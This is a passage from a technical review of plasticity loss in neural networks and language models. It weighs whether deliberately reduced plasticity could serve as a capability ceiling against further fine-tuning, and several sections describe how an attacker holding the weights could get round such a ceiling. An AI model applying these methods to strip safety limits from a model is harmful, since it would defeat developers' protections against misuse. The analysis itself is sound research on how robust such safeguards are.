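A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold. If four units have mean activities of 4.2, 2.4, 1.32 and 0.08, dividing by the layer's average of 2 gives scores of 2.1, 1.2, 0.66 and 0.04. With a threshold of 0.1, the last unit is dormant, though it still fires occasionally and gets a little gradient. With a threshold of zero, only units that never produce output are dormant.

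The share of dormant units rose steadily as DQN agents learned Atari games, and it rose faster when the agents made more updates per step. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs. The number of dormant units fell over time when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when the researchers periodically shuffled them, jumping at each shuffle. Agents that learned from a fixed store of past play also accumulated dormant units, but not if their training targets were fixed too. Changing targets therefore seem to be the main cause, and changing inputs a minor one.

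Once a unit became dormant, it usually stayed that way, and removing dormant units did not hurt the agent's performance. But they seemed to hinder new learning. The researchers took an agent with many dormant units and trained it to reproduce the outputs of a better agent. The agent got worse during this training, while a network that started with random weights kept improving. The two networks differed in much more than their dormant units, though, so this comparison can't show how much of the failure those units caused.

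*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* examined what happens just after the targets change. The researchers trained a small network to memorise random labels for handwritten digits, then shuffled the labels. The network now assigned high probability to the wrong label for nearly every digit, and the quickest way to lower the loss was to make all its predictions less confident. During this phase, gradients tended to push a unit's sum up for all the digits or down for all of them, and the large errors made the steps large. The number of units whose sums were negative on every input rose sharply. Some of these units recovered later, as the network began to fit the new labels.

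The Adam optimiser can make this worse. It changes each weight by $-\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon)$, where $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With common settings, $m$ keeps 90% of its old value at each step and $v$ keeps 99.9%. Suppose a gradient has stayed at 0.001 for a long time, because the network has learned its task, and then jumps to 1. After a dozen steps, $m$ has reached about 0.72 but $\sqrt{v}$ is only about 0.11, so the weight moves 6.6 times as fast as usual. In an experiment with random labels in *Understanding plasticity in neural networks*, steps like these put most of a small network's ReLU units permanently below zero. A larger $\varepsilon$ and a faster-moving $v$ prevented this.

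A unit's activity does not always show whether it can learn. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) found that in some newer architectures, resetting the units with low activity scores did not restore an agent's ability to learn. The paper argues that the score describes a unit's current output, while its gradients are better evidence of how well it can adapt. A ReLU unit can also fail by being active on every input. Gradients still pass through it, but it outputs its weighted sum unchanged. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* calls these zombie units, and a deep network with enough of them can compute little more than a linear one.

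Even a unit whose sum is negative on every input may recover if the network uses layer normalisation, which gives the sums within a layer a mean of zero and a standard spread. Each unit's sum then slightly affects the outputs of the other units in the layer. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proves that a small gradient reaches the inactive unit this way if the normalisation comes before the ReLU. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so even a very small one can produce a useful step.

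One advantage of using dormant units as a capability ceiling is that the network's current performance doesn't depend on them. But anyone who has the weights can find these units by running some data through the network, and can then reinitialize their weights.

### Growing weights, shrinking steps

Weights tend to get larger during training unless something holds them back. In a network with normalisation, this slows learning in a way that is easy to calculate. Normalisation divides a layer's signals by their own spread, so if someone multiplies all the layer's weights by 10, the signals and the spread both grow tenfold and the output stays the same. In general, for any positive number $c$,

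$$L(c\theta) = L(\theta), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \nabla L(c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The second equation comes from differentiating the first. Longer weights get smaller gradients, and a step of a given size also turns a long vector less than a short one. The direction of the weights is all that affects the output, so these two effects multiply. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, writes the effective learning rate under plain gradient descent as

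$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$, the norm, is the length of the weight vector. Take weights of length 1, a gradient of length 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. The step has length 0.05, which is 5% of the weights' length. If the weights grow to length 10, the gradient falls to 0.05 and the step to 0.005, which is only 0.05% of their length. A tenfold larger norm has made learning a hundred times slower.

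Adam removes one of the two effects. It divides by the typical size of the gradient, so its steps don't shrink when the gradients do. The step in the example stays at 0.05, but that is only 0.5% of the longer weights. The effective rate under Adam is therefore $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert$, and a tenfold larger norm makes learning ten times slower. Newton's method, which also uses curvature, would avoid the problem completely, but the matrix it needs is too large to compute for most networks.

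Normalisation also makes the weights grow. Since changing the weights' length has no effect on the loss, the gradient is at right angles to the weights, and a step in that direction always makes them longer. By Pythagoras, weights of length 1 that take a step of length 0.1 grow to $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) describes the result as an automatic decay of the learning rate. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective rate in the first layer of a 32-layer image network trained on CIFAR-100 fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs. With weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, the effective rate stayed roughly constant as long as the nominal rate was unchanged.

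On a single task this slowing down often helps, because small steps are useful near the end of training. It becomes a problem when the task changes and the network needs large steps again. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues trained a small image network on random labels for CIFAR-10 and replaced the labels 500 times. With layer normalisation, the network's weights grew, its outputs became less sensitive to changes in the weights, and it did worse on later tasks. When the researchers repeated the run but restored the weights to their original length after every task, without changing their direction, the network performed as well as a freshly initialised one even after hundreds of tasks.

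This is unusually clear evidence of a cause, because the rescaling changed only how the network learned and left its outputs unchanged. It also means that weight growth is a very weak barrier to further learning, because anyone with the weights could do the same rescaling before fine-tuning or raise the learning rate.

Without normalisation, growing weights cause almost the opposite problem. In a version of the network without it, the outputs became more and more sensitive to each weight until training was unstable, and performance on new tasks again declined. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* adds that weights in different layers often grow at different speeds, so a learning rate that suits one layer is wrong for another.

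### Fewer directions to learn in

A network with normal gradients and step sizes may still learn slowly because few of the directions its weights can move in affect the loss. Researchers look for this problem in the network's features and in the curvature of its loss.

The features of an input are the activities of the last layer before the output. If the network has 500 such units but they all rise and fall together, it really has only one feature. Effective rank puts a number on this. It uses the singular values of the matrix of features, which give the strength of each independent direction, and turns them into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1:

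$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Features can lose rank without any change of task. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* trained networks to output random numbers for images of digits, with a large constant added to every number. The networks represented the constant with one strong direction, which dominated everything else. They then learned new random numbers slowly, and the larger the constant had been, the worse they did. A developer could in principle choose the amount of damage by choosing the constant. However, the effect depends on the network predicting quantities, whereas language models predict probabilities. The effect went away when the researchers had a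 reinforcement-learning agent predict probabilities over a set of possible values.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues, together called its spectrum, give the curvature of the loss along a set of characteristic directions. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $(1 - \eta\lambda)$. Suppose two directions have curvatures 100 and 1, so the condition number is 100. The learning rate has to stay below 0.02, or the steps along the steep direction overshoot by more each time. At a rate of 0.01, gradient descent reaches the minimum along the steep direction in one step. Along the shallow direction, the remaining distance shrinks by only 1% per step, so it takes about 690 steps to fall to a thousandth of its starting value. If the shallow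 curvature were 0.01 instead of 1, it would take about 69,000.

Prakash, He and colleagues argue in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025; ICML 2026) that networks that have lost plasticity have too many directions with little curvature. They used the long series of two-category ImageNet tasks designed by Dohare and colleagues, and computed the curvature spectrum at the start of each new task. At task 50, a network trained in the ordinary way had many directions with useful curvature. By task 300, all but a few isolated eigenvalues were close to zero. Networks with more usable curvature at the start of a task tended to reach higher accuracy by the end of it.

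They set the line between fast and slow directions by the training budget. If the network has $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, and a fast direction is one where no more than a fraction $\gamma$ of the error survives, then the curvature must be at least

$$\epsilon \approx \frac{-\ln \gamma}{\eta K}$$

With $\gamma = 0.001$, $\eta = 0.01$ and 1,000 steps, the threshold is about 0.69. In a simplified network, where only the first layer learns and the set of active units for each input stays fixed, more than a fraction $\gamma$ of the error in the slow directions provably remains after $K$ steps. A new task is therefore out of reach if much of its initial error lies in those directions.

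Whoever does the training sets the budget in this formula. Training for ten times as many steps lowers the threshold to 0.069, and any direction with a curvature between the old and new thresholds becomes fast. Only directions with no curvature remain untrainable. Spectral collapse therefore seems to increase the training needed for further learning rather than prevent it, and the locking factor also measures resistance as this increase.

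The collapse seems to come from earlier training, not from the new tasks. Prakash and colleagues study a network that recognises digits with scrambled pixels. They prove that in a very wide version of their simplified network, a new scramble leaves the underlying geometry unchanged, so a network with fresh weights can learn every scramble equally easily. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* reports a similar finding from comparing two copies of a network, one trained by gradient descent on changing targets and the other moved by steps of the same size in random directions. Curvature became more extreme in both, but the largest eigenvalues grew much faster under gradient descent. Gradients from different examples also began to conflict in the trained copy, but not in the other, so that a step which helped with one example hurt another.

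Prakash and colleagues link curvature to features by approximating the number of directions with any curvature in a single layer as the number of independent directions in its inputs multiplied by the number in its error signals. A layer with 100 independent input directions and 10 independent error directions has up to 1,000 directions with curvature. If its inputs shrink to 20 directions, that limit falls to 200. They conclude that inactive units, growing weights and falling rank are different aspects of the same collapse.

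High feature rank does not guarantee that a network can learn. When Prakash and colleagues used a penalty that only kept feature rank high, the networks still lost plasticity in all four test settings. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a network can have nearly full rank and be completely stuck. For example, suppose a network has 100 training examples, with a separate feature for each of 98 of them and no active features for the last two, and all its output weights are zero. The new task's targets are 0 for the 98 examples, which the network already outputs, and 1 and −1 for the last two. All of the error is on examples with no active features, so the output weights get no gradient. The earlier weights get none either, because their gradients pass through output weights of zero. The feature rank is 98 out of a possible 100,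 but no learning rate or number of steps will help. By contrast, a wide enough network with random hidden weights would almost certainly remove most of the error in a single step.

Wang and colleagues say that they deliberately made their examples artificial, so we can't tell from the proofs how often this happens. The proofs do show that being stuck depends on the task as well as the network. The network above would learn quickly if the new answers concerned the other 98 examples.

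Spectral collapse, a loss of curvature in which the Hessian's rank falls, may well be a common way for networks to fail, but it can't explain every failure either. *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (2025) describes a network with weight decay whose Hessian kept a high rank while its accuracy fell to about 0.1. Another network, with a similarly stable rank but a different penalty on its weights, kept an accuracy of about 0.65.

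### Traps that gradient descent cannot leave

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that gradient descent sometimes can't repair this damage by raising the rank again, even when low rank makes the loss on a new task high. They describe sets of weight settings at which the gradient always points along the set, so a network that enters one stays inside, whatever data it trains on next.

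One kind of trap is a frozen unit, whose activation function is flat on every input the network receives, like the ReLU unit above with its bias of −2. Its incoming weights get no gradient, so they never change. The proof is short because it assumes what is difficult to show, that the activation function will also be flat on all future inputs.

Cloned units cause the other kind of failure, in which every weight may still be getting a gradient. For example, a network with two inputs, two ReLU units in the middle and two outputs might be trained to output $(1, 0)$ for the input $(1, 0)$, and $(0, 1)$ for the input $(0, 1)$. This is easy if each middle unit handles one of the inputs. But if all eight weights are 0.5, both middle units output 0.5 on the first input, and each output of the network is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The errors are −0.5 on the first output and +0.5 on the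 second.

A weight's gradient is the activity of the sending unit multiplied by the error at the receiving unit. For both weights leading into the first output, the first input gives a gradient of $0.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.25$. Both weights therefore change by the same amount, and the middle units remain identical. The second input gives +0.25 for the same two weights, so the gradients cancel over the two examples. The gradients for the weights into the second output cancel in the same way, and the weights into the middle units get no gradient. The network will therefore output $(0.5, 0.5)$ for both inputs however long it trains.

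Joudaki and colleagues prove this for networks of any size, and the clones need not have identical weights. They divide the units into groups, where units in the same group share an activation function and have no connections among themselves. The result holds if all units in a group receive the same total weight from every other group and send the same total weight to every other group. Equal incoming totals give the units the same output, and equal outgoing totals give them the same error. Every weight between two groups therefore gets the same gradient, so a gradient step changes them all by the same amount and the totals stay equal. If every group is a pair, training can change the weights in only about a quarter as many independent directions as there are weights.

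The proof covers plain gradient descent on batches of any kind, in any order. It also covers momentum and Adam if the optimiser's running averages start out the same for all the clones. Weight decay can break the pattern because it shrinks clones with different weights by different amounts. Dropout also breaks it because it switches off one clone and not another.

Clones stay identical because they get equal gradients, and random noise makes those gradients unequal. In the small network above, suppose noise changes the first middle unit's incoming weights to 0.51 and 0.49, and the second unit's to 0.49 and 0.51. The gradients for the two weights into the first output no longer cancel, and come to −0.01 for the weight from the first unit and +0.01 for the weight from the second. Gradient descent raises the first weight and lowers the second, which makes the units more different and the next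 gradients larger, so even a small initial difference grows.

Some traps can be more stable than this. If the loss rises in every direction away from the set, gradient descent will bring a disturbed network back. Joudaki and colleagues have no general theory of which case is more common, but most of the traps they tested were easy to leave. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, doubled its width by cloning every unit, and continued training. With plain gradient descent or Adam, the large network stayed limited to what the small one could do. Adding noise 1% of the size of the gradient to a single step was enough to start its escape. Vision transformers, image networks built like language models, also escaped after a small disturbance but did not move far from the trap.

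These impossibility theorems therefore depend on a condition that an attacker can break by adding noise or dropout, which takes a line or two of code. A lasting trap would have to withstand disturbance on the tasks that attackers care about, not just on the developer's own, and nobody has yet shown how to build one.

### Why a well-trained network might drift into a trap

Joudaki and colleagues also claim that networks move towards these traps because of properties that make them good at their current task. Late in training, an image classifier often gives nearly the same features to every picture in a category, which is called neural collapse. The features then span only about as many directions as there are categories. This compression helps the network generalise because it discards detail that isn't needed to tell the categories apart. But it also leaves many units close to being clones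 of each other, and the next task may depend on the discarded detail.

Passing signals through a nonlinear activation function provably weakens any partial correlation between units and so raises the effective rank. The correlations can stop changing only when every pair of units is either completely uncorrelated or perfectly correlated, and perfectly correlated units are clones, apart from a possible change of sign. The same tendency to weaken correlations also produces frozen units, because a ReLU separates correlated signals better when its bias is more negative, but a more negative bias also makes it inactive on more inputs. The proof assumes that the sums entering the units follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true in trained networks.

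The researchers tested the idea on 40 tasks in a row, each with five categories of small photographs. As accuracy on the training data fell, the share of inactive units rose in three types of network, and the share of duplicates rose in a vision transformer. These results fit the theory but don't show that the networks were in the traps the theorems describe. The researchers counted two units as duplicates if the similarity between their activities was above 0.95, while the proof requires exact duplicates. A network that is only close to a trap can still move away from it, perhaps slowly.

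If the claim is right, it supports the idea of a ceiling, because the same process could produce both skill at present tasks and difficulty with later ones. A developer might then not have to damage a model to make it rigid. The claim also fits Sokar and colleagues' finding that removing dormant units does no harm. But many people fine-tune well-trained networks successfully, so any such effect must often be weak or easy to overcome.

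### Several causes at once

*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* compared possible mechanisms by measuring four quantities in 128 DQN agents to see which best predicted loss of plasticity. These were the size of the weights, the rank of the weights, the rank of the features and the number of inactive units. The agents trained on simple tasks made from image datasets, and the researchers regularly copied each one to test how well the copy could learn random new targets in 2,000 steps. Each quantity was associated with better learning in some settings and worse learning in others. For example, larger weights were associated with more loss of plasticity on tasks made from CIFAR-10 photographs, but slightly less on tasks made from handwritten digits. Some agents lost plasticity without any saturated units.

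The paper concludes that none of the four can be the cause, because a real cause should have an effect in the same direction everywhere. This is a little too strict, since one cause can mask another. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, by several of the same researchers, gives an example. If all of a network's units are saturated, no gradient gets through, so the weights stop growing. The most damaged networks may then have small weights, even though weight growth does slow learning in the others. The correlations do show that no single one of the four explains every case.

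*A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* reached the same conclusion by comparing individual networks. Weights and curvature grew similarly in two networks that differed only in the slope of their activation function, but only one of them failed badly. Gradients shrank faster in a network that stayed trainable than in one that failed.

Different causes may still lead to much the same condition. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* compared networks that had lost plasticity through large target values, through inactive units, or while using an activation function that can't go completely flat. It measured how closely the gradients of a network's outputs aligned for each pair of examples. These gradients were mostly independent in a fresh network but overlapped much more in all three damaged networks, so a training step on one example also changed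 the outputs for many others. This finding makes the single collapse that Prakash and colleagues describe easier to reconcile with the evidence for many causes, because they measured a closely related quantity.

The best evidence that the causes are independent is that fixing one often leaves another still causing damage. The paper compares the repairs to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover. Layer normalisation keeps the units' sums in a healthy range but doesn't stop the weights from growing. A penalty on large weights does, though it doesn't keep individual units active. Together, the two repairs nearly eliminated the loss of plasticity in every image-classification test the researchers tried, and accuracy tended to rise over 20 tasks in a row. In reinforcement learning the penalty interfered with learning, so the researchers used layer normalisation without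 it.

Even that combination failed in a test by Prakash and colleagues, where networks trained on digits with scrambled pixels still lost plasticity. Used alone, a penalty on large weights failed on the series of ImageNet tasks. Dohare and colleagues' method of resetting little-used units failed when categories of photographs arrived a few at a time.

Damaging a model in several ways at once might help a developer, since an attacker would need several repairs and wouldn't know in advance which ones. But the attacker can try the known repairs together and needs only one combination that works. The attacker may also not need to repair the damage at all. In the agents that *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* examined, the learning curves sloped downwards less steeply the longer the agent had trained, but they did not level off early at a high loss. This suggests that many of these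 networks were still learning at the end of the 2,000 steps.

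## Do large language models lose plasticity?

Most of the networks in these experiments were small and classified images or played games. Large language models have far more weights and usually see each piece of text only once. The most direct test so far found that language models can lose plasticity too, but the loss was small, and in the larger models it followed a long period in which more training made them better at learning.

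### A long test on eight languages

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained eight GPT-style models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, which would dominate the totals for the smaller models. They cycled the models through the eight languages up to 48 times, or 1.9 trillion tokens, and ran the Vietnamese probe after each cycle.

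At first, training on other languages helped the larger models with Vietnamese. The area under the loss curve fell by 0.5% for the 53M model and by more than 1.5% for the 314M model. The area started to rise right after the first cycle for the 5M and 12M models, and it eventually rose for all eight models.

These changes are so small that the language a model last trained on could hide them. In a separate check on the 27M model, the area was 2.65 just after training on English and 2.70 just after training on Japanese, a difference of 2%. So when the researchers tested models partway through a cycle, they did so only after Chinese, German or Russian, which help about equally with Vietnamese.

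The decline was also slow. The 27M model was at its best after 80 billion tokens, and its score only became worse than after the first cycle at 320 billion. The image network, by contrast, could no longer memorise random labels after 50 tasks. Still, the percentages don't translate directly into a locking factor. Loss falls slowly late in training, so making up a 1% difference in loss could take much more than 1% extra training.

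The researchers also trained the three smallest of these models, up to 27M, on a constant mixture of the eight languages. All three eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The 27M model lasted longer than before, scoring worse than at its first test only after 475 billion tokens. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* attributed much of the loss in its experiments to abrupt changes of task, but these results show that a language model can lose plasticity without them. Ordinary pretraining might therefore also cause a loss of plasticity, although nobody has run this test on a large model.

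### How the turning point depends on size

For each model, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated the point at which further training stopped helping with Vietnamese and began to hurt:

| Parameters (millions) | Turning point (tasks) | Turning point (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 |
| 27 | 16 | 80 |
| 39 | 18 | 90 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 |
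| 314 | 118 | 590 |

They then fitted a power law to these eight points:

$$T = 0.000013 \times P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of tasks, each of 5 billion tokens. For a model with one billion parameters, $P^{0.8269}$ is about 27.7 million, so $T$ is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For one trillion parameters, $T$ is about 109,000 tasks, or roughly 540 trillion tokens. Making a model ten times larger delays the turning point by a factor of 6.7. The researchers conclude that size postpones the loss but can't prevent it, and that each further increase in size buys proportionally less delay.

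These numbers are discouraging for anyone who hopes that large models will reach a ceiling on their own. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives 15 trillion tokens as the training budget of Llama-3-8B, an open model that Meta trained for unusually long. A trillion-parameter model would need 36 times as much text just to reach the turning point, where it learns best. The law puts the turning point of an 8-billion-parameter model at about 10 trillion tokens, so Llama-3-8B should already be past it. Yet people routinely fine-tune that model, so either the law doesn't apply to it or being somewhat past the turning point makes little practical difference.

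The trillion-parameter figure is also very uncertain, because it extrapolates to a model some 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment. The standard error of the exponent is 0.10. Two standard errors either side gives a range from 0.62 to 1.03, so the data can't rule out that the turning point grows in direct proportion to size. For the 53M model, the law gives 32 tasks and the experiment gave 54. The researchers fitted other curves to the same points, and these lead to wildly different predictions for large models:

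| Curve | Typical error on a model left out of the fit | Turning point at 1 billion parameters | Turning point at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 18 tasks | 1.8 trillion tokens | 540 trillion tokens |
| Logarithmic | 25 tasks | 0.6 trillion tokens | 1.6 trillion tokens |
| Linear | 31 tasks | 1.9 trillion tokens | 1,800 trillion tokens |

The power law had the smallest error, which is some reason to prefer it. But results from eight small models aren't enough to determine which curve holds for large ones. All eight also had the same weight decay and a learning rate that stayed constant after a short warm-up, and different training settings might move the turning point.

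### Signs inside the models

The usual warning signs did not reliably track the loss of plasticity. Average weight size mostly grew during training, but in the 106M model it fell steadily between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while the model was getting worse at learning Vietnamese. In the 53M model it rose over the first seven cycles, while the model was getting better.

Dormant units, which are much less active than the rest of their layer, came to make up more than 95% of one layer in the 53M model and nearly 80% of one layer in the 106M model. Their share did not rise after the fifth cycle in the 12M model, but that model kept getting worse and lost more plasticity than either of the other two.

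Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that gather information from earlier tokens. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can access. The entropy of these weights, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, is high if the head spreads the weight evenly and low if it puts nearly all of it on a few tokens. The researchers called a head lazy if its average entropy was above 90% of the maximum, and collapsed if it was below 10%. The share of collapsed heads rose in the 53M model but fell in the 106M model, although both lost plasticity. Lazy heads became more common before the turning point in the 106M model and after it in the 12M model. In the 53M model, all the heads in one layer collapsed for several cycles and then recovered.

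A training test like the Vietnamese probe would therefore be the only dependable check for a developer who deliberately reduced a language model's plasticity.

### Overtraining

Overtraining is pretraining for so long that later fine-tuning gives worse results. Springer and colleagues found it in OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters and published copies from many points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. More pretraining always improved the model before fine-tuning, but did not always improve the fine-tuned version. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several tests of reasoning and knowledge. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy pretrained on 1.5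 trillion tokens.

The effect depended on the task and the model. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, extra pretraining harmed some of the model's other abilities but not its performance on that task. They saw no overtraining in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that both results fit their law, which predicts a turning point at 1.8 trillion tokens for models with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for those with 7 billion.

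This agreement may be a coincidence, because the harm from overtraining seems to be largely forgetting. Springer and colleagues attribute it to what they call progressive sensitivity. They pretrained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. At first, extra pretraining improved a model more than it increased the damage, but beyond some point the damage grew faster than the improvement. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. At a high enough rate, even performance on the fine-tuning task eventually got worse.

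Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, describe overtrained models as more plastic, since they take up new features more readily as well as losing old ones. If that is right, overtraining is a poor way to limit further learning. The model would lose some general ability, but an attacker with one harmful purpose could still teach it what they wanted.

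Rofin and colleagues also dispute that the number of tokens is the main cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which allows the weights to settle in more sharply curved regions. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ overshoots where curvature is above $2/\eta$, so cutting the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit from 200 to 2,000. Fine-tuning with large steps does more damage in these sharper regions.

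In two of the models they examined, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, the learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell at the end. Sharpness, which the researchers estimated by adding noise to the weights, stayed steady in both models until the rate began to fall, then rose rapidly. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same time. This timing is good evidence for their explanation, though they acknowledge that it doesn't prove causation.

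The number of tokens may still matter. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished pretraining with a learning rate of zero, and those trained on more tokens were more sensitive. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

### Learning rates and weight decay in pretraining

If a falling learning rate makes a model harder to fine-tune, keeping the rate constant should help. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning each at a wide range of learning rates. The models pretrained at a constant rate had a higher loss after pretraining but did better after fine-tuning. Averaged over three benchmarks, they scored 0.3 points higher than the best model with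 a falling rate at the smaller size, and 1.1 points higher at the larger. The advantage was 0.7 points for a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the most compute-efficient amount for that size.

Models whose learning rate had fallen were in regions of the loss landscape two to three times as sharp, and sharper models tended to do worse after fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues instead blamed loss of plasticity on too little curvature. Both can be true if a network has a few sharply curved directions and many nearly flat ones, which gives it a high condition number, but neither team tested this on the other's networks.

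Stronger weight decay also helps. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters using different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Developers typically set weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for the six reasoning tasks was 1.0 with 20 tokens of pretraining per parameter, and 0.3 for a model with 140.

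In that longer run, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss after pretraining, 2.609, compared with 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0. But the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better after fine-tuning, and this advantage held across different fine-tuning learning rates and batch sizes. A developer who chooses weight decay by pretraining loss alone may therefore get a less adaptable model.

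Han and colleagues offer several possible reasons why models pretrained with stronger weight decay learned better afterwards. These models fitted their pretraining text less closely, and the topic and sentiment of a text were easier to read from their internal representations. The matrices that determine which tokens each attention head attends to also had lower rank, about half as high at a weight decay of 1.0. Low rank accompanied better learning here, although low-rank features in other networks often accompanied worse learning. They caution that the benefits might not hold for very large models or much longer pretraining, where a lower pretraining loss could matter more.

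A developer who wanted a less adaptable model could use little weight decay and let the learning rate fall to zero. This probably wouldn't raise the pretraining loss, and might lower it in a long training run. But many developers already train their models this way, and other people fine-tune those models without difficulty. The known effects of these settings are large enough to matter to a developer, but much too small to prevent anyone from fine-tuning the model.

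### What supervised fine-tuning leaves for reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often train a model to copy good answers, which they call supervised fine-tuning, and then use reinforcement learning to improve it further. Too much of the first stage can reduce what the second achieves. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, describe this with what they call a plasticity-ceiling framework. They model a score on mathematical problems as

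$$P(x) = P_{\text{sft}} + \frac{A - P_{\text{sft}}}{1 + (x/C)^{-B}}$$

leaving out a small correction for the change of stage. Here $P_{\text{sft}}$ is the score after supervised fine-tuning, $x$ is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, and $A$ is the score that the curve approaches as $x$ grows without limit. $C$ is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how sharply the curve rises. Ding and colleagues call $A$ the ceiling, and $A - P_{\text{sft}}$ the model's plasticity.

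Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 77.3 after supervised fine-tuning on 889,000 worked solutions. Its estimated ceiling was 84.0, which left 6.7 points to gain from reinforcement learning. When fine-tuning stopped after a tenth of that computation, the ceiling was only 80.7. More fine-tuning therefore raised the ceiling up to a point, and the ceiling fell sharply only when the model overfitted badly. This happened on a set of 102,000 easier problems, where the loss on unseen solutions rose at least 10% above its lowest value and the room for further improvement collapsed.

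Plasticity in this framework differs slightly from the ability to learn within a fixed budget, because a model that starts near the top of a test has little room to improve, even if it learns as well as ever. The ceiling is the level where one method would probably stop improving on one set of problems. It doesn't limit what the weights can learn, and a different method or new problems might take the model beyond it.

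Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, found clearer signs of harm from earlier training. They gave copies of EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, either 2 or 32 passes through the same mathematical solutions, followed by identical reinforcement learning:

| Supervised fine-tuning | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
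| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |

The scores are averages over eight benchmarks. The model with 32 passes started slightly ahead and finished behind, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain its smaller gain. Its gradients were larger during reinforcement learning, yet its weights changed less. In a similar comparison using Qwen3-8B on two customer-service tasks, the overtrained model finished only 2.1 points behind on average and did better on one task.

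Part of the problem may be that the overtrained model's predictions had become too concentrated. Their entropy was 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the other model, so it nearly always chose the same next token. The researchers' reinforcement-learning method samples eight answers to each problem and rewards those that score above the group's average. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, none scores above the average, so none is rewarded. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt gets eight equal scores less than 1% of the time, but one with a 99% chance gets them 92% of the time. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) also notes that models learn most from problems they solve some of the time.

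A model can therefore fail to improve because it gets too little useful feedback, even if its weights could still change. This can also happen to a model that has had no fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone raised Llama-3.2-3B's score only from 2.1 to 3.0. After supervised fine-tuning, it could reach 70.4. An attacker might get past a stall by first showing the model worked examples. Liu and colleagues recovered the lost gain by mixing in weights from the original model.

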